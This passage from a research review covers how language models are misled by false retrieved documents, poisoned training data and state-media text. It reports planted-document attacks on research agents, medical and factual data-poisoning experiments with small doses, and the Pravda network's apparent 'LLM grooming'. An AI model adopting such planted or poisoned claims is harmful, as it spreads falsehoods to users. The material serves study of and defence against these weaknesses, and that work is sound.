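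where $T$ and $S$ are the teacher's and the student's answer probabilities, $U$ is a prompt without repetition, $R$ is the same prompt with one table repeated, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ. The first term preserves the old preferences and the second removes the effect of repetition. The training examples used only newspapers and private persons as sources.

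Repetition had much less effect on the student, when combined with a prompt about credibility, in tests on government and social media sources. The effect of repeating unattributed information against a government source fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, while 72.5% of the original preference for the government source remained. When social media was the repeated source, the effect fell by 78.3%. It's encouraging that the improvement extended to unfamiliar kinds of source. But the test involved one small model choosing between two tables, and web pages that repeat a claim usually reword it.

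### Newer models

All these models are at least a year and a half old. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models, some much newer, on 500 invented scenarios. In one part, two observers disagree about a fact. In the scenario, one observer was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swap only the two records and measure how often the model switches from one observer's claim to the other's.

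Taken at face value, the better record has a weight of ln 7 = 1.95 and the worse one a weight of 0. A careful reader who had to choose would always follow the observer with the better record, so the swap should move the choice by 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as correct, because the evidence doesn't settle which is true, but 100 points is a natural benchmark. The last column below shows how far the choice moved when they changed the time of an event instead.

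| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 87 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 58 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 68 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99–100% | 0 points | 44 points |

All six models could identify which observer had the better record. GPT-6 Sol used this information perfectly, while Qwen3.8-27B did not use it at all. In 2025, the SMeL Test exposed this gap between identifying the more reliable source and using that knowledge. The gap persists in some 2026 models, but at least one did not show it under these conditions.

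Time influenced GPT-5.4 and the Qwen model much more than reliability did. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* reports the same tendency in a different set of synthetic conflicts, where the models followed recency more consistently than explicit information about reliability. Recency is often a good guide, such as when a death toll rises during a rescue operation, but it is easy to fake because anyone can put today's date on an old rumour.

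Zhang and colleagues also tested how models treat copied reports. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation moved them by 6 points, and adding one whose report rested on a separate observation moved them by 59. These shifts roughly match the log-odds calculation and are quite unlike the behaviour that Schuster and colleagues found. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol also distinguished separate observations from shared ones, by 75 and 42 points, though the difference for GPT-6 Sol was only 0.7 points in another arrangement of the evidence. The contrast with Schuster and colleagues' findings may be partly because these models are newer. However, the scenarios also state where each report came from, which ordinary web pages seldom do.

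Search results also don't include a site's track record, such as being right 7 times out of 8, so a model has to know something about the site. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested that knowledge with 132 real news sites, using the combined ratings of Lin and colleagues as the measure of reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the pupil–teacher ratio in Angola in 1984. Then they told each model that a named site gave a certain figure, which was either the true value or a third, half, two times or three times that value, and asked again.

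A model with good judgment would move its answer further towards a figure from a reliable site, but none of the 13 models did so to any useful extent. When two sites gave equally false figures for the same question, the more reliable one produced the larger shift 51 or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The size of the shift correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03), though both correlations are tiny. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures, with GPT-5 keeping a correct answer 92% of the time, but they were no better at taking the source into account.

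Two weaknesses contribute to this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated at only 0.41 with the experts' ratings. The models then followed their own ratings only partly, with a correlation of 0.46 between the rating and the size of the shift. Better knowledge of websites would solve only part of the problem.

The newest model in that study was GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-6 Sol's perfect score on explicit track records makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that current models also do better with real site names. It is also much easier to see the difference between a government registry and an anonymous user than between two news sites, which may be why the source influenced the models Schuster and colleagues tested but hardly influenced these.

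### False documents against a model's own knowledge

In the SMeL Test and the work on source preferences, the models had no relevant knowledge of their own. Another group of experiments uses questions that the model can already answer and adds a document that contradicts its answer.

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduced ConflictingQA, a dataset that pairs contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages on both sides. The models tested relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored scientific references and a neutral tone, which people consider important. *ClashEval* (2024) measured both kinds of error. When the model was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus (the 2024 version) 31%. When the document was right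 and the model wrong, both followed the document about 90% of the time. Claude Opus was thus better at rejecting false documents while accepting true ones about as often, which a test with only false documents could not have shown.

By far the largest of these experiments uses MisBench, a dataset by Peng and colleagues. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had Llama 3 70B write passages that contradict them in three ways. Some passages swap in a wrong fact of the same type. Others date the wrong fact to a future period. The rest describe the subject differently, so that a familiar name seems to belong to someone else. Each passage comes in six styles: encyclopedia entry, news report, scientific reference, blog, technical prose and confident prose. The 12 models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

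Models that knew the answer to a question kept it less than 20% of the time after reading one false passage. They did considerably better when a true passage accompanied the false one, as in the SMeL Test. On simple questions, false passages were more persuasive when they read like an encyclopedia or a scientific source, while on questions that required combining two facts, models were more susceptible to news reports and confident prose.

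Peng and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a passage was misinformation. GPT-4o correctly flagged 91% of the passages with a simple factual swap when it knew the fact, and 88% when it didn't. They conclude from results like these that models can detect falsehoods through inconsistencies in the text, even without relevant knowledge, but I would be wary of that conclusion.

The score counts only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would get full marks. That may be why the 3-billion version of Qwen2.5 scored 73% on simple swaps of facts it knew, while the 7-billion version scored 14%. In the proposed remedy, the model writes its own passage about the subject from a Wikipedia description and compares it with the passage it was given. This raised Llama 3 8B's detection rate on simple swaps from 18% to 71%, but without a count of false alarms it is hard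 to say how much the model's judgment improved.

Yigit-Sert's experiment, whose baseline of true Wikipedia passages was mentioned earlier, gave models three passages with each question and varied how many were false, from none to all three. The table shows how often each model abandoned an answer that it had got right without documents.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
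| 0 | 38% | 42% |
| 1 | 42% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 58% |
| 3 | 57% | 56% |

GPT-4o got about three more questions wrong, out of 74, with each of the first two false passages, and about eight more with the third. The last true passage therefore seems to have offered some protection, as a true document did in the tests that paired it with a false one. With so few questions, the size of each step is uncertain, and Llama's slight improvement in the last row comes to about one question. In one of the errors, a model given three false passages answered that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight.

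The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted, but the prompt template had no place for a passage's source, and the false passages imitated Wikipedia's tone. The models could judge passages only by their content and by what they already knew. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how well models use their own knowledge to resist false text, but it provides little evidence about how well they judge sources.

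A model that seems certain of an answer can still be misled. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. That figure comes from a pilot study. In the main tests, with a single piece of misleading material, the same model still answered roughly 70 to 85% of such questions correctly, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on the amount and type of misleading context.

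The main tests also suggest that a model is more likely to keep a correct answer when it knows related facts. Xu and colleagues checked this by asking, for instance, about the rest of a mathematician's career as well as the one post in question. When a peer gave a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell by 18% where it knew the related facts well and by 29% where it knew them poorly. Accuracy fell further when the false claim came from more authoritative sources. One dissenting agent that gave the right answer helped markedly. Asking the model to reconsider its answer helped fairly consistently, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes backfired. The gap between well-known and poorly known related facts did not clearly narrow in larger versions of Qwen2.5.

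### Agents that search for themselves

Research agents search repeatedly before they write, which gives them more chances both to encounter a false document and to check it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested which effect is stronger. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers devised a false conclusion and added documents supporting it to those the agents could retrieve. They ran two open-source agent programs, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models from 2026: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

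Without planted documents, no report endorsed the invented conclusion, as expected, since an agent is unlikely to reach it by itself. With one planted document, 54.7% of reports endorsed it on average. More planted documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three documents and 58.3% with five. Placing the documents first or last in the search results made almost no difference.

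The timing of the false material mattered far more. Agents adopted it in 40.5% of reports when it arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote their conclusions. They evidently have some chance to find contrary evidence or drop the false claim while they are still searching, but very little once they start writing the conclusions.

The agents responded to fake signs of quality. Documents that claimed to come from a prestigious institution misled them 61.0% of the time, compared with 46.2% for those that claimed an obscure one. Documents in the style of a research paper misled them 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research reacted more sharply to the institution, adopting 54% of false conclusions attributed to prestigious institutions and only 8% of those attributed to obscure ones. An institution's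 name on a document is weak evidence of where it came from, because anyone can type it there. In the log-odds calculation, $r$ therefore depends on who actually published the document.

Before the experiment, five models with web search checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. The agents ran on three of these five models. So a model could recognise a document as misleading when checking it was its only task, and still build a report on it. The SMeL Test found the same gap in older models on a less realistic task. One weakness of the design is that DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the documents, helped to check them, ran some of the agents and graded all the reports, though the researchers compared its grades with human ones.

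### What invented documents isolate and leave out

Experiments can use invented subjects to show where a model's answer came from, since the model cannot have learned it in training. They can also use matched pairs of documents that differ only in the source's name, so any change in the answer must come from the name.

These experiments are limited because they remove one of a reader's best defences, prior knowledge of the subject. Most people reject the story about microscopic bees because they know something about bees, whatever site it appears on. Schuster and colleagues deliberately made both versions of each fact equally plausible, and they acknowledge that real conflicts often set a likely claim against an unlikely one. Their results probably apply more to obscure subjects, where a model has little prior information to draw on, than to famous conspiracy theories.

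A language model wrote most of the false documents in these experiments, which may exaggerate the danger. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models preferred model-written text. The documents are also fluent and address the question directly, whereas real rumours are often badly written, off the point or buried in a comment thread. But this difference will matter less as language models write more of the web.

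Most of the tests also demand a single answer, when a good reply might give both figures and explain which is better supported. The SMeL Test marks such a reply wrong. For numerical estimates, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measures partial reliance instead, with the index

$$SPI = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c},$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is one source's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources'. If three sources average 12 deaths, a fourth gives 40 and the model settles on 19, the index is 7/28, or 0.25. This shows how much weight the odd source received, which a right-or-wrong score cannot. For a death toll, of course, a compromise may be a number that nobody reported.

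As with abstention, a model can pass a test that contains only false documents by rejecting every document. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends asking the same question with a genuine update, with a plausible false update and with insufficient evidence, then counting how often the model changes its answer when it should and when it shouldn't. Few of the experiments above do this, though *ClashEval* (2024) came close.

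Other researchers are restoring parts of the search process by letting agents decide what to read from a fixed set of documents, so that every model has the same choices. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), agents see a list of ten saved articles for each question and decide which to open. Five of the 50 articles contain misinformation or conspiracy claims, such as an unsupported allegation that fabricated mail ballots changed Senate results in Nevada. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) replays stored Google results, with manipulated pages among them, for 44 tasks. One of its conditions tests whether agents treat pages that cite each other as independent corroboration.

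Even these tests guarantee that a false document is within reach. The risk to an ordinary user depends on two factors:

$$P(\text{false answer from a bad source}) = P(\text{bad source retrieved}) \times P(\text{model adopts it} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

Controlled experiments estimate how often a model adopts the claim in a persuasive false document. The share of answers this makes wrong also depends on how often searches return such documents, which varies with the search engine, the topic and how hard someone has worked to fill the results with them. If searches returned one for 2% of questions, and the model adopted its claim 55% of the time, about 1.1% of answers would be wrong for this reason. On a topic where half of searches returned one, the figure would be 27.5%.

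## Experiments on unreliable material in training data

Researchers can swap a retrieved document and ask the question again, but changing what a model learned in training requires retraining it. Retraining is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it to a commercial model. Researchers therefore look for traces of unreliable text in finished models, search public training collections for it, or retrain small models themselves.

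### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which some people answer wrongly because of a superstition, a conspiracy theory or a common misconception. They tested early drafts on GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. They were looking for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text.

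The training loss explains why such answers might appear. Suppose that 60% of the sentences that begin "If you break a mirror" end with a prediction of seven years of bad luck. The loss is lowest when the model gives that ending a probability of 60%, so a model that fits the text better will come closer to 60%. The test also took the most probable words each time, so a model that gave this ending a 60% probability would always answer with it.

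If models learn misconceptions from their training text, larger models should be less truthful, because they fit that text better. The results matched this prediction, with the largest model in one family 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with similar wording that didn't involve a misconception.

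The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counted as a truthful answer. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

These results are out of date. In January 2025, Lin, Chua and Evans reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the strongest model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level. They found that the most capable models now often scored highest, and attributed this partly to the further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text. Even models without that training seemed to improve with size.

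Many people used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. The new version offers one true and one false answer, but it has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that true answers begin with a negation 25% of the time and false ones only 6%. It describes a classifier that scores 68.9% using six features of style, where guessing would score 50%. The questions have also been public since 2021, so many models have probably seen them in training.

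TruthfulQA has a more serious limitation as evidence about training data, because nobody examined the data. Lin, Hilton and Evans inferred the cause of the models' errors from their pattern. That inference was reasonable, but stronger evidence would require examining the training text.

### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, made the fullest attempt so far to follow one kind of text from the web into a model's answers. They studied what they call state-coordinated media, which is news that a government scripts or selects. Their Chinese collection combined 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of Xi Jinping. They ran six studies, which support different kinds of conclusion:

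| Study | What the researchers did | Main result | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched CulturaX, a public training collection, for state-coordinated text | 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched (1.64%) | Developers who use such collections will train on this text unless they remove it |
| 2 | Gave five commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases | The models completed 3 to 10% of them | The models had probably seen the text |
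| 3 | Trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted news | After 6,400 documents, its answers were more pro-government nearly 80% of the time | Cause, in one small model |
| 4 | Put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English | Human raters found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons | The language of the question changes the answer |
| 5 | Repeated this with real users' questions | The same tendency in every model tested | The same, for realistic questions |
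| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries | Local-language answers were more favourable where the press was less free | Correlation |

The first study compared nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents with the state collection. It used the same cosine formula as retrieval systems, but applied it to counts of five-word sequences instead of vectors of meaning. A document matched if the cosine was at least 0.2, which for two texts of equal length means sharing about a fifth of their sequences. One research assistant judged that 86% of the pairs just above this threshold involved copying, and another judged that 95% did. Most matched documents shared only some passages with the state collection, often because a web page had collected material from several places.

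The overall match rate was 1.64%, but it varied widely by topic. Between 3.3% and 24.0% of documents that mention particular Chinese leaders or political institutions matched, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was near the average. What a model learns about the Communist Party's congresses therefore depends far more on state text than what it learns about football does.

Waight and colleagues also point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to one. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts state text wherever it appears, but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they matched both by wording, the ratio was still 12 to one.

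Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so a developer who blocked those domains would leave most of the text in place. For the same reason, a count by domain can give a much lower figure. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched another public collection, FineWeb, for pages from state media outlets and found that they make up 0.2% of its Chinese text. Twelve per cent of 1.64% is also 0.2%, but the close match is partly luck because the two teams used different collections and lists of sites.

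Even when counted by domain, state outlets supply a large share of pages in smaller languages, such as 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In English they supply only about 0.2%, but the share of those pages that comes from outlets under government editorial control, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, since pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. They applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels classify the US government's own foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

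### From exposure to effect

CulturaX is public, but companies do not disclose what their commercial models are trained on, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text, gave each model the first ten words, and counted a phrase as memorised if the continuation was close enough to the original. They ran the main test in January 2025 on versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models completed state phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state phrases were also inherently less predictable, so good guessing is unlikely to explain the result. But a model could have learned a phrase from someone who quoted it to criticise it, and memorising a phrase does not show that it affects the model's other answers.

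The third study tests for an effect directly and is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training data. They started from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from 2023 that had been trained on very little Chinese text. They further trained copies of it, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave every copy the same English training in how to answer questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had not been trained on the Chinese documents. If the documents had no effect, GPT-4o would rate each side's answers more favourable about half the time.

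All three sets made the answers more favourable to China's government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. Part of the shift therefore comes from Chinese text in general, so scripting alone does not account for the figure of nearly 80%. The comparison with other state-controlled news is more informative because those articles covered similar events. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China "is not an autocratic country" and praised its people's democracy. The copy trained on other state-controlled news answered that the political system was a hybrid, and the copy trained on web text still answered that China was an autocratic state.

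The effect was largest for questions in Chinese, and it spread most to languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

This is good evidence that such text can bias a model, but much weaker evidence of how far it has biased commercial models. The test models were trained on the state text last, and models tend to be influenced more by text they see late in training. A commercial model is trained on state text mixed in with everything else, and then goes through much longer training in how to answer. Waight and colleagues acknowledge both points and describe the result as a plausible mechanism.

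### Asking in two languages

If commercial models did learn from state media, the effect should be stronger in the language of those media. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had given in November 2023, one to a question in Chinese and one to its English version. The researchers translated the answers so that both were in the same language, and did not tell the assistants which was which. On questions unrelated to China, the assistants chose the Chinese-language answer as more favourable 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

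In a larger test in spring 2024, language models judged the Chinese-language answer to be the more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The gap was bigger for the more capable models of that generation. For the fifth study, the researchers used 822 real questions that users had asked ChatGPT about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same tendency.

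In these two experiments, the researchers varied the language of the question and showed that it changes the answer. Attributing that change to state media is an inference. Chinese writing about China might be more favourable than English writing even without state control, as people everywhere tend to write more warmly about their own country.

The sixth study compares countries to test whether national warmth explains why models answer more favourably in the local language. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language, so that most text in the language comes from one media system. In early 2025 they asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. The local-language answers were relatively more favourable where press freedom was low. In the freest countries they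 were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so, although national warmth should have produced a gap there too. The researchers found no such pattern when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so a generally flattering style in some languages is an unlikely explanation.

But press freedom correlates with many other things, including wealth, the amount of text in a language and what citizens dare to write online. Censorship can also bias a text collection by removing criticism, even if the collection contains no scripted articles. Waight and colleagues reasonably count this as part of state control, but it is a different mechanism from the one in their third study.

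Work on other countries shows that the language of training text is a poor guide to its content, which makes it hard to tell what in that text caused a model's answers. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), three models' answers about the war in Ukraine varied with the language of the question in a way that resembles public opinion, votes at the United Nations and aid to Ukraine. State media could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary people writing what they think. In *Friend or Foe?* (2026), Saiga, a model with extra training on Russian text, rejected Russian disinformation more firmly than the average of the models tested. The paper suggests that Saiga's Russian training text included journalism and historical writing that contests the official story.

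Governments can also influence models by means other than training data. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions in both languages. A gap that large probably comes more from how the developer, under Chinese regulation, trained the model to answer than from web text that all developers share.

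### The rerun on current models

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half. By the time it appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, companies had largely retired the models it covered, so the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones.

*Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, reports that all nine models in the new language test, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The test compares each model only with itself, so a model that is equally biased in both languages scores 50%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small gap, with the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 59% of comparisons, but its English answers about China were already strongly favourable.

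Old and new figures are hard to compare because the method changed. A panel of six models now does most of the judging, which should be better than having a model judge its own developer's products. The researchers also leave out questions that a model refused to answer. *Cross-National Audit* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions in the Chinese test, and that in the comparison of countries DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. If models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, the remaining answers may understate or overstate the gap. The link between low press freedom and favourable local-language answers still appears in the newer models.

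*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models also complete more of the state phrases. Some of that increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment, they could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and a match now counts anywhere in the reply. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within each model is more reliable, and in most of these comparisons the model still completes the state phrases more often.

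The rerun did not include the causal experiment, so the evidence that state text changes a model's answers still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

### A favourable answer may be true

None of the six studies measured whether an answer was false. The judges chose which of two answers "reflects more positively" on a leader, institution or country. If one answer about a government described a fall in poverty and the other described the arrest of lawyers, the first would win even if both were accurate. Both answers could also be propaganda, or both sober, and the judges would still have to pick one. A figure of 75.3% could therefore occur with no false claims or with a very high rate of them.

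The English answers could also be biased. The gap would be the same if they were too harsh and the Chinese answers were fair. The main pattern across countries mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese as the point of comparison, so it does not depend on English, but comparing languages cannot establish what a correct answer would be.

Some of the answers are false by most standards. Few political scientists outside China would accept the claim that the country is a democracy, but people disagree about what "democracy" means, so the claim is harder to refute than a wrong date. The more typical harm is probably that an answer leaves out what a reader in a freer country would expect to see, and a fact-checker who examines its individual statements finds nothing wrong.

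The influence can be harmless or even useful. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues looked at vaccination schedules, which differ between countries and are published by health authorities in consistent wording. The results suggest that these authorities shape models' answers too. The researchers write in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026) that they have no evidence that governments wrote for language models in the past. This distinguishes most of this material from LLM grooming, which researchers suspect Russia's Pravda network of doing.

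### Medical misinformation in small amounts

Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training collection and trained models on the result, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that the collection was the Pile and that a language model wrote the false text. The researchers compared these models with models trained on the clean collection. Clinical reviewers judged passages from the models for harm without knowing which model had written them.

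The risk of harmful medical answers rose significantly when misinformation made up as little as 0.001% of the training data. The average effect was modest, at about 5% according to Carew, who wrote a digest for clinicians and considers the use of a single training dataset an important limitation.

A share that small can matter because the false text competes mainly with other text on the same subject. If 0.1% of a collection concerns a certain treatment, false material about it that makes up 0.001% of the collection is 1% of the text about that treatment. For a rare disease, the same amount could be most of the text. State media are similarly concentrated, making up 1.64% of Chinese documents overall and up to 24% of those on certain political subjects.

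Scores on the usual open medical benchmarks did not distinguish the damaged models from the clean ones. These benchmarks cover all of medicine. If 5 questions out of 1,000 touch the affected subject, a model that gets all 5 wrong loses half a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise. The questions also tend to be multiple choice, and a model can pick the right option but still write something dangerous when a patient asks an open-ended question.

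Tian and Rizoiu found the same result outside medicine. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, on false statements about capital cities and another on true statements about the same cities, then gave both 14,042 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. The accuracy of the copy trained on false statements was 4.4 points below that of the original model, but the copy trained on true statements lost nearly as much. The difference between the two copies was 0.3 points, well within the noise, so the extra training had caused the drop and the test could not detect the falsehoods.

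Alber and colleagues propose checking the answers instead. They use a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical knowledge as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software can compare the claims in an answer with these links and flag any that the links don't support. Nobody has to find the bad documents or even know that there are any. However, the graph has to be correct and up to date, and the check will presumably flag some true findings that are too new to be in it.

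### How much false text it takes

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) varied the number of training documents per false fact. Qwen3-8B, a model from 2025, was trained on documents about 40 false facts. Its belief rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Most of the increase came by 100 documents, and at that point the model still rejected most of the false facts. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models usually came to believe false facts only after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and implausible facts needed more.

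By contrast, Tian and Rizoiu's models gave the false answer almost every time after 1,000 statements per fact. This is partly because they checked only which of two named cities the model gave the higher probability, a much weaker test than whether a belief carries over to new situations. The amount of false text needed for a model to adopt a falsehood therefore depends on how researchers measure belief, how plausible the claim is, how much true text the model has read about it and whether the false text came early or late in training.

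The wording of unreliable posts in training data can matter more than their quantity. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on bushfire posts that put the number of arson arrests at more than 180. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit deliberately. Such posts made up about 1.8% of a short training run. The models then wrote of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, although most of the questions had not mentioned arson. This compared with 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

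They then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false accounts of arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but described the charges correctly led to no false accounts of arrests.

More training on other subjects may not remove a falsehood that a model has learned. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, the false capitals appeared in 121 of 165 answers before such training and in 146 afterwards. Training on the true statements restored correct answers to direct questions. In the worst case, though, models that again preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time chose the correct card in only 10.8% of rounds of the card game, where guessing would give 12.5%. Models that had never seen the false statements reached 88.4% after the same corrective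 training.

That test used only three runs of one model and replaced every true statement in the added text with a false one. When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, accuracy in the game was 82.7% after correction. This makes it more plausible that developers could limit the damage by adding fact-checks to the training text, as long as they test more than the direct answer.

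## Audits that ask chatbots about known false claims

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents or the training text. An audit instead tests a finished product. The auditor asks a chatbot prepared questions, lets it search the web with the index and filters its maker provides, and scores the answers. The resulting error rate reflects both how often searches return bad sources and how often the model relies on them, but it doesn't separate the two.

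Many auditors ask chatbots about claims that fact-checkers have found to be false. Two such audits, done within about two months of each other in early 2025, tested claims linked to the same Russian network of websites. Chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers in one audit and 5% in the other.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that publish in dozens of languages and target 49 countries. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and found that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea administers it. The sites only copy and translate material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials.

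Hardly anyone reads the network's websites. One of the English sites averaged 955 visitors a month, yet the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. It concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines and called the tactic LLM grooming. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since a contractor paid by the article might also fill websites that nobody reads. Some propagandists do have the idea of influencing AI, though. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

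NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based network. It published the results in March 2025, in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*. Its analysts wrote three prompts for each claim. An "innocent" prompt asks whether the claim is true, a "leading" prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a "malign" prompt tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions meant to bypass its safeguards.

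Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. Eight of the chatbots cite sources, and seven of those linked to Pravda articles, in 56 answers altogether. NewsGuard asked the chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app. Six of the ten repeated the claim as fact, although the app had never been available in Ukraine.

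### Why another audit found 5%

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions on 22 April 2025. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three "general" questions concerned well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Five "specific" questions closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern.

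| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten | ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2 |
| Prompts | 45: innocent, leading and malign | 13 yes-or-no questions |
| Answers per chatbot and prompt | 1 | 8 |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counts as a false answer | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | Confirms the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers with Pravda links | 12.4% | 8.2% |

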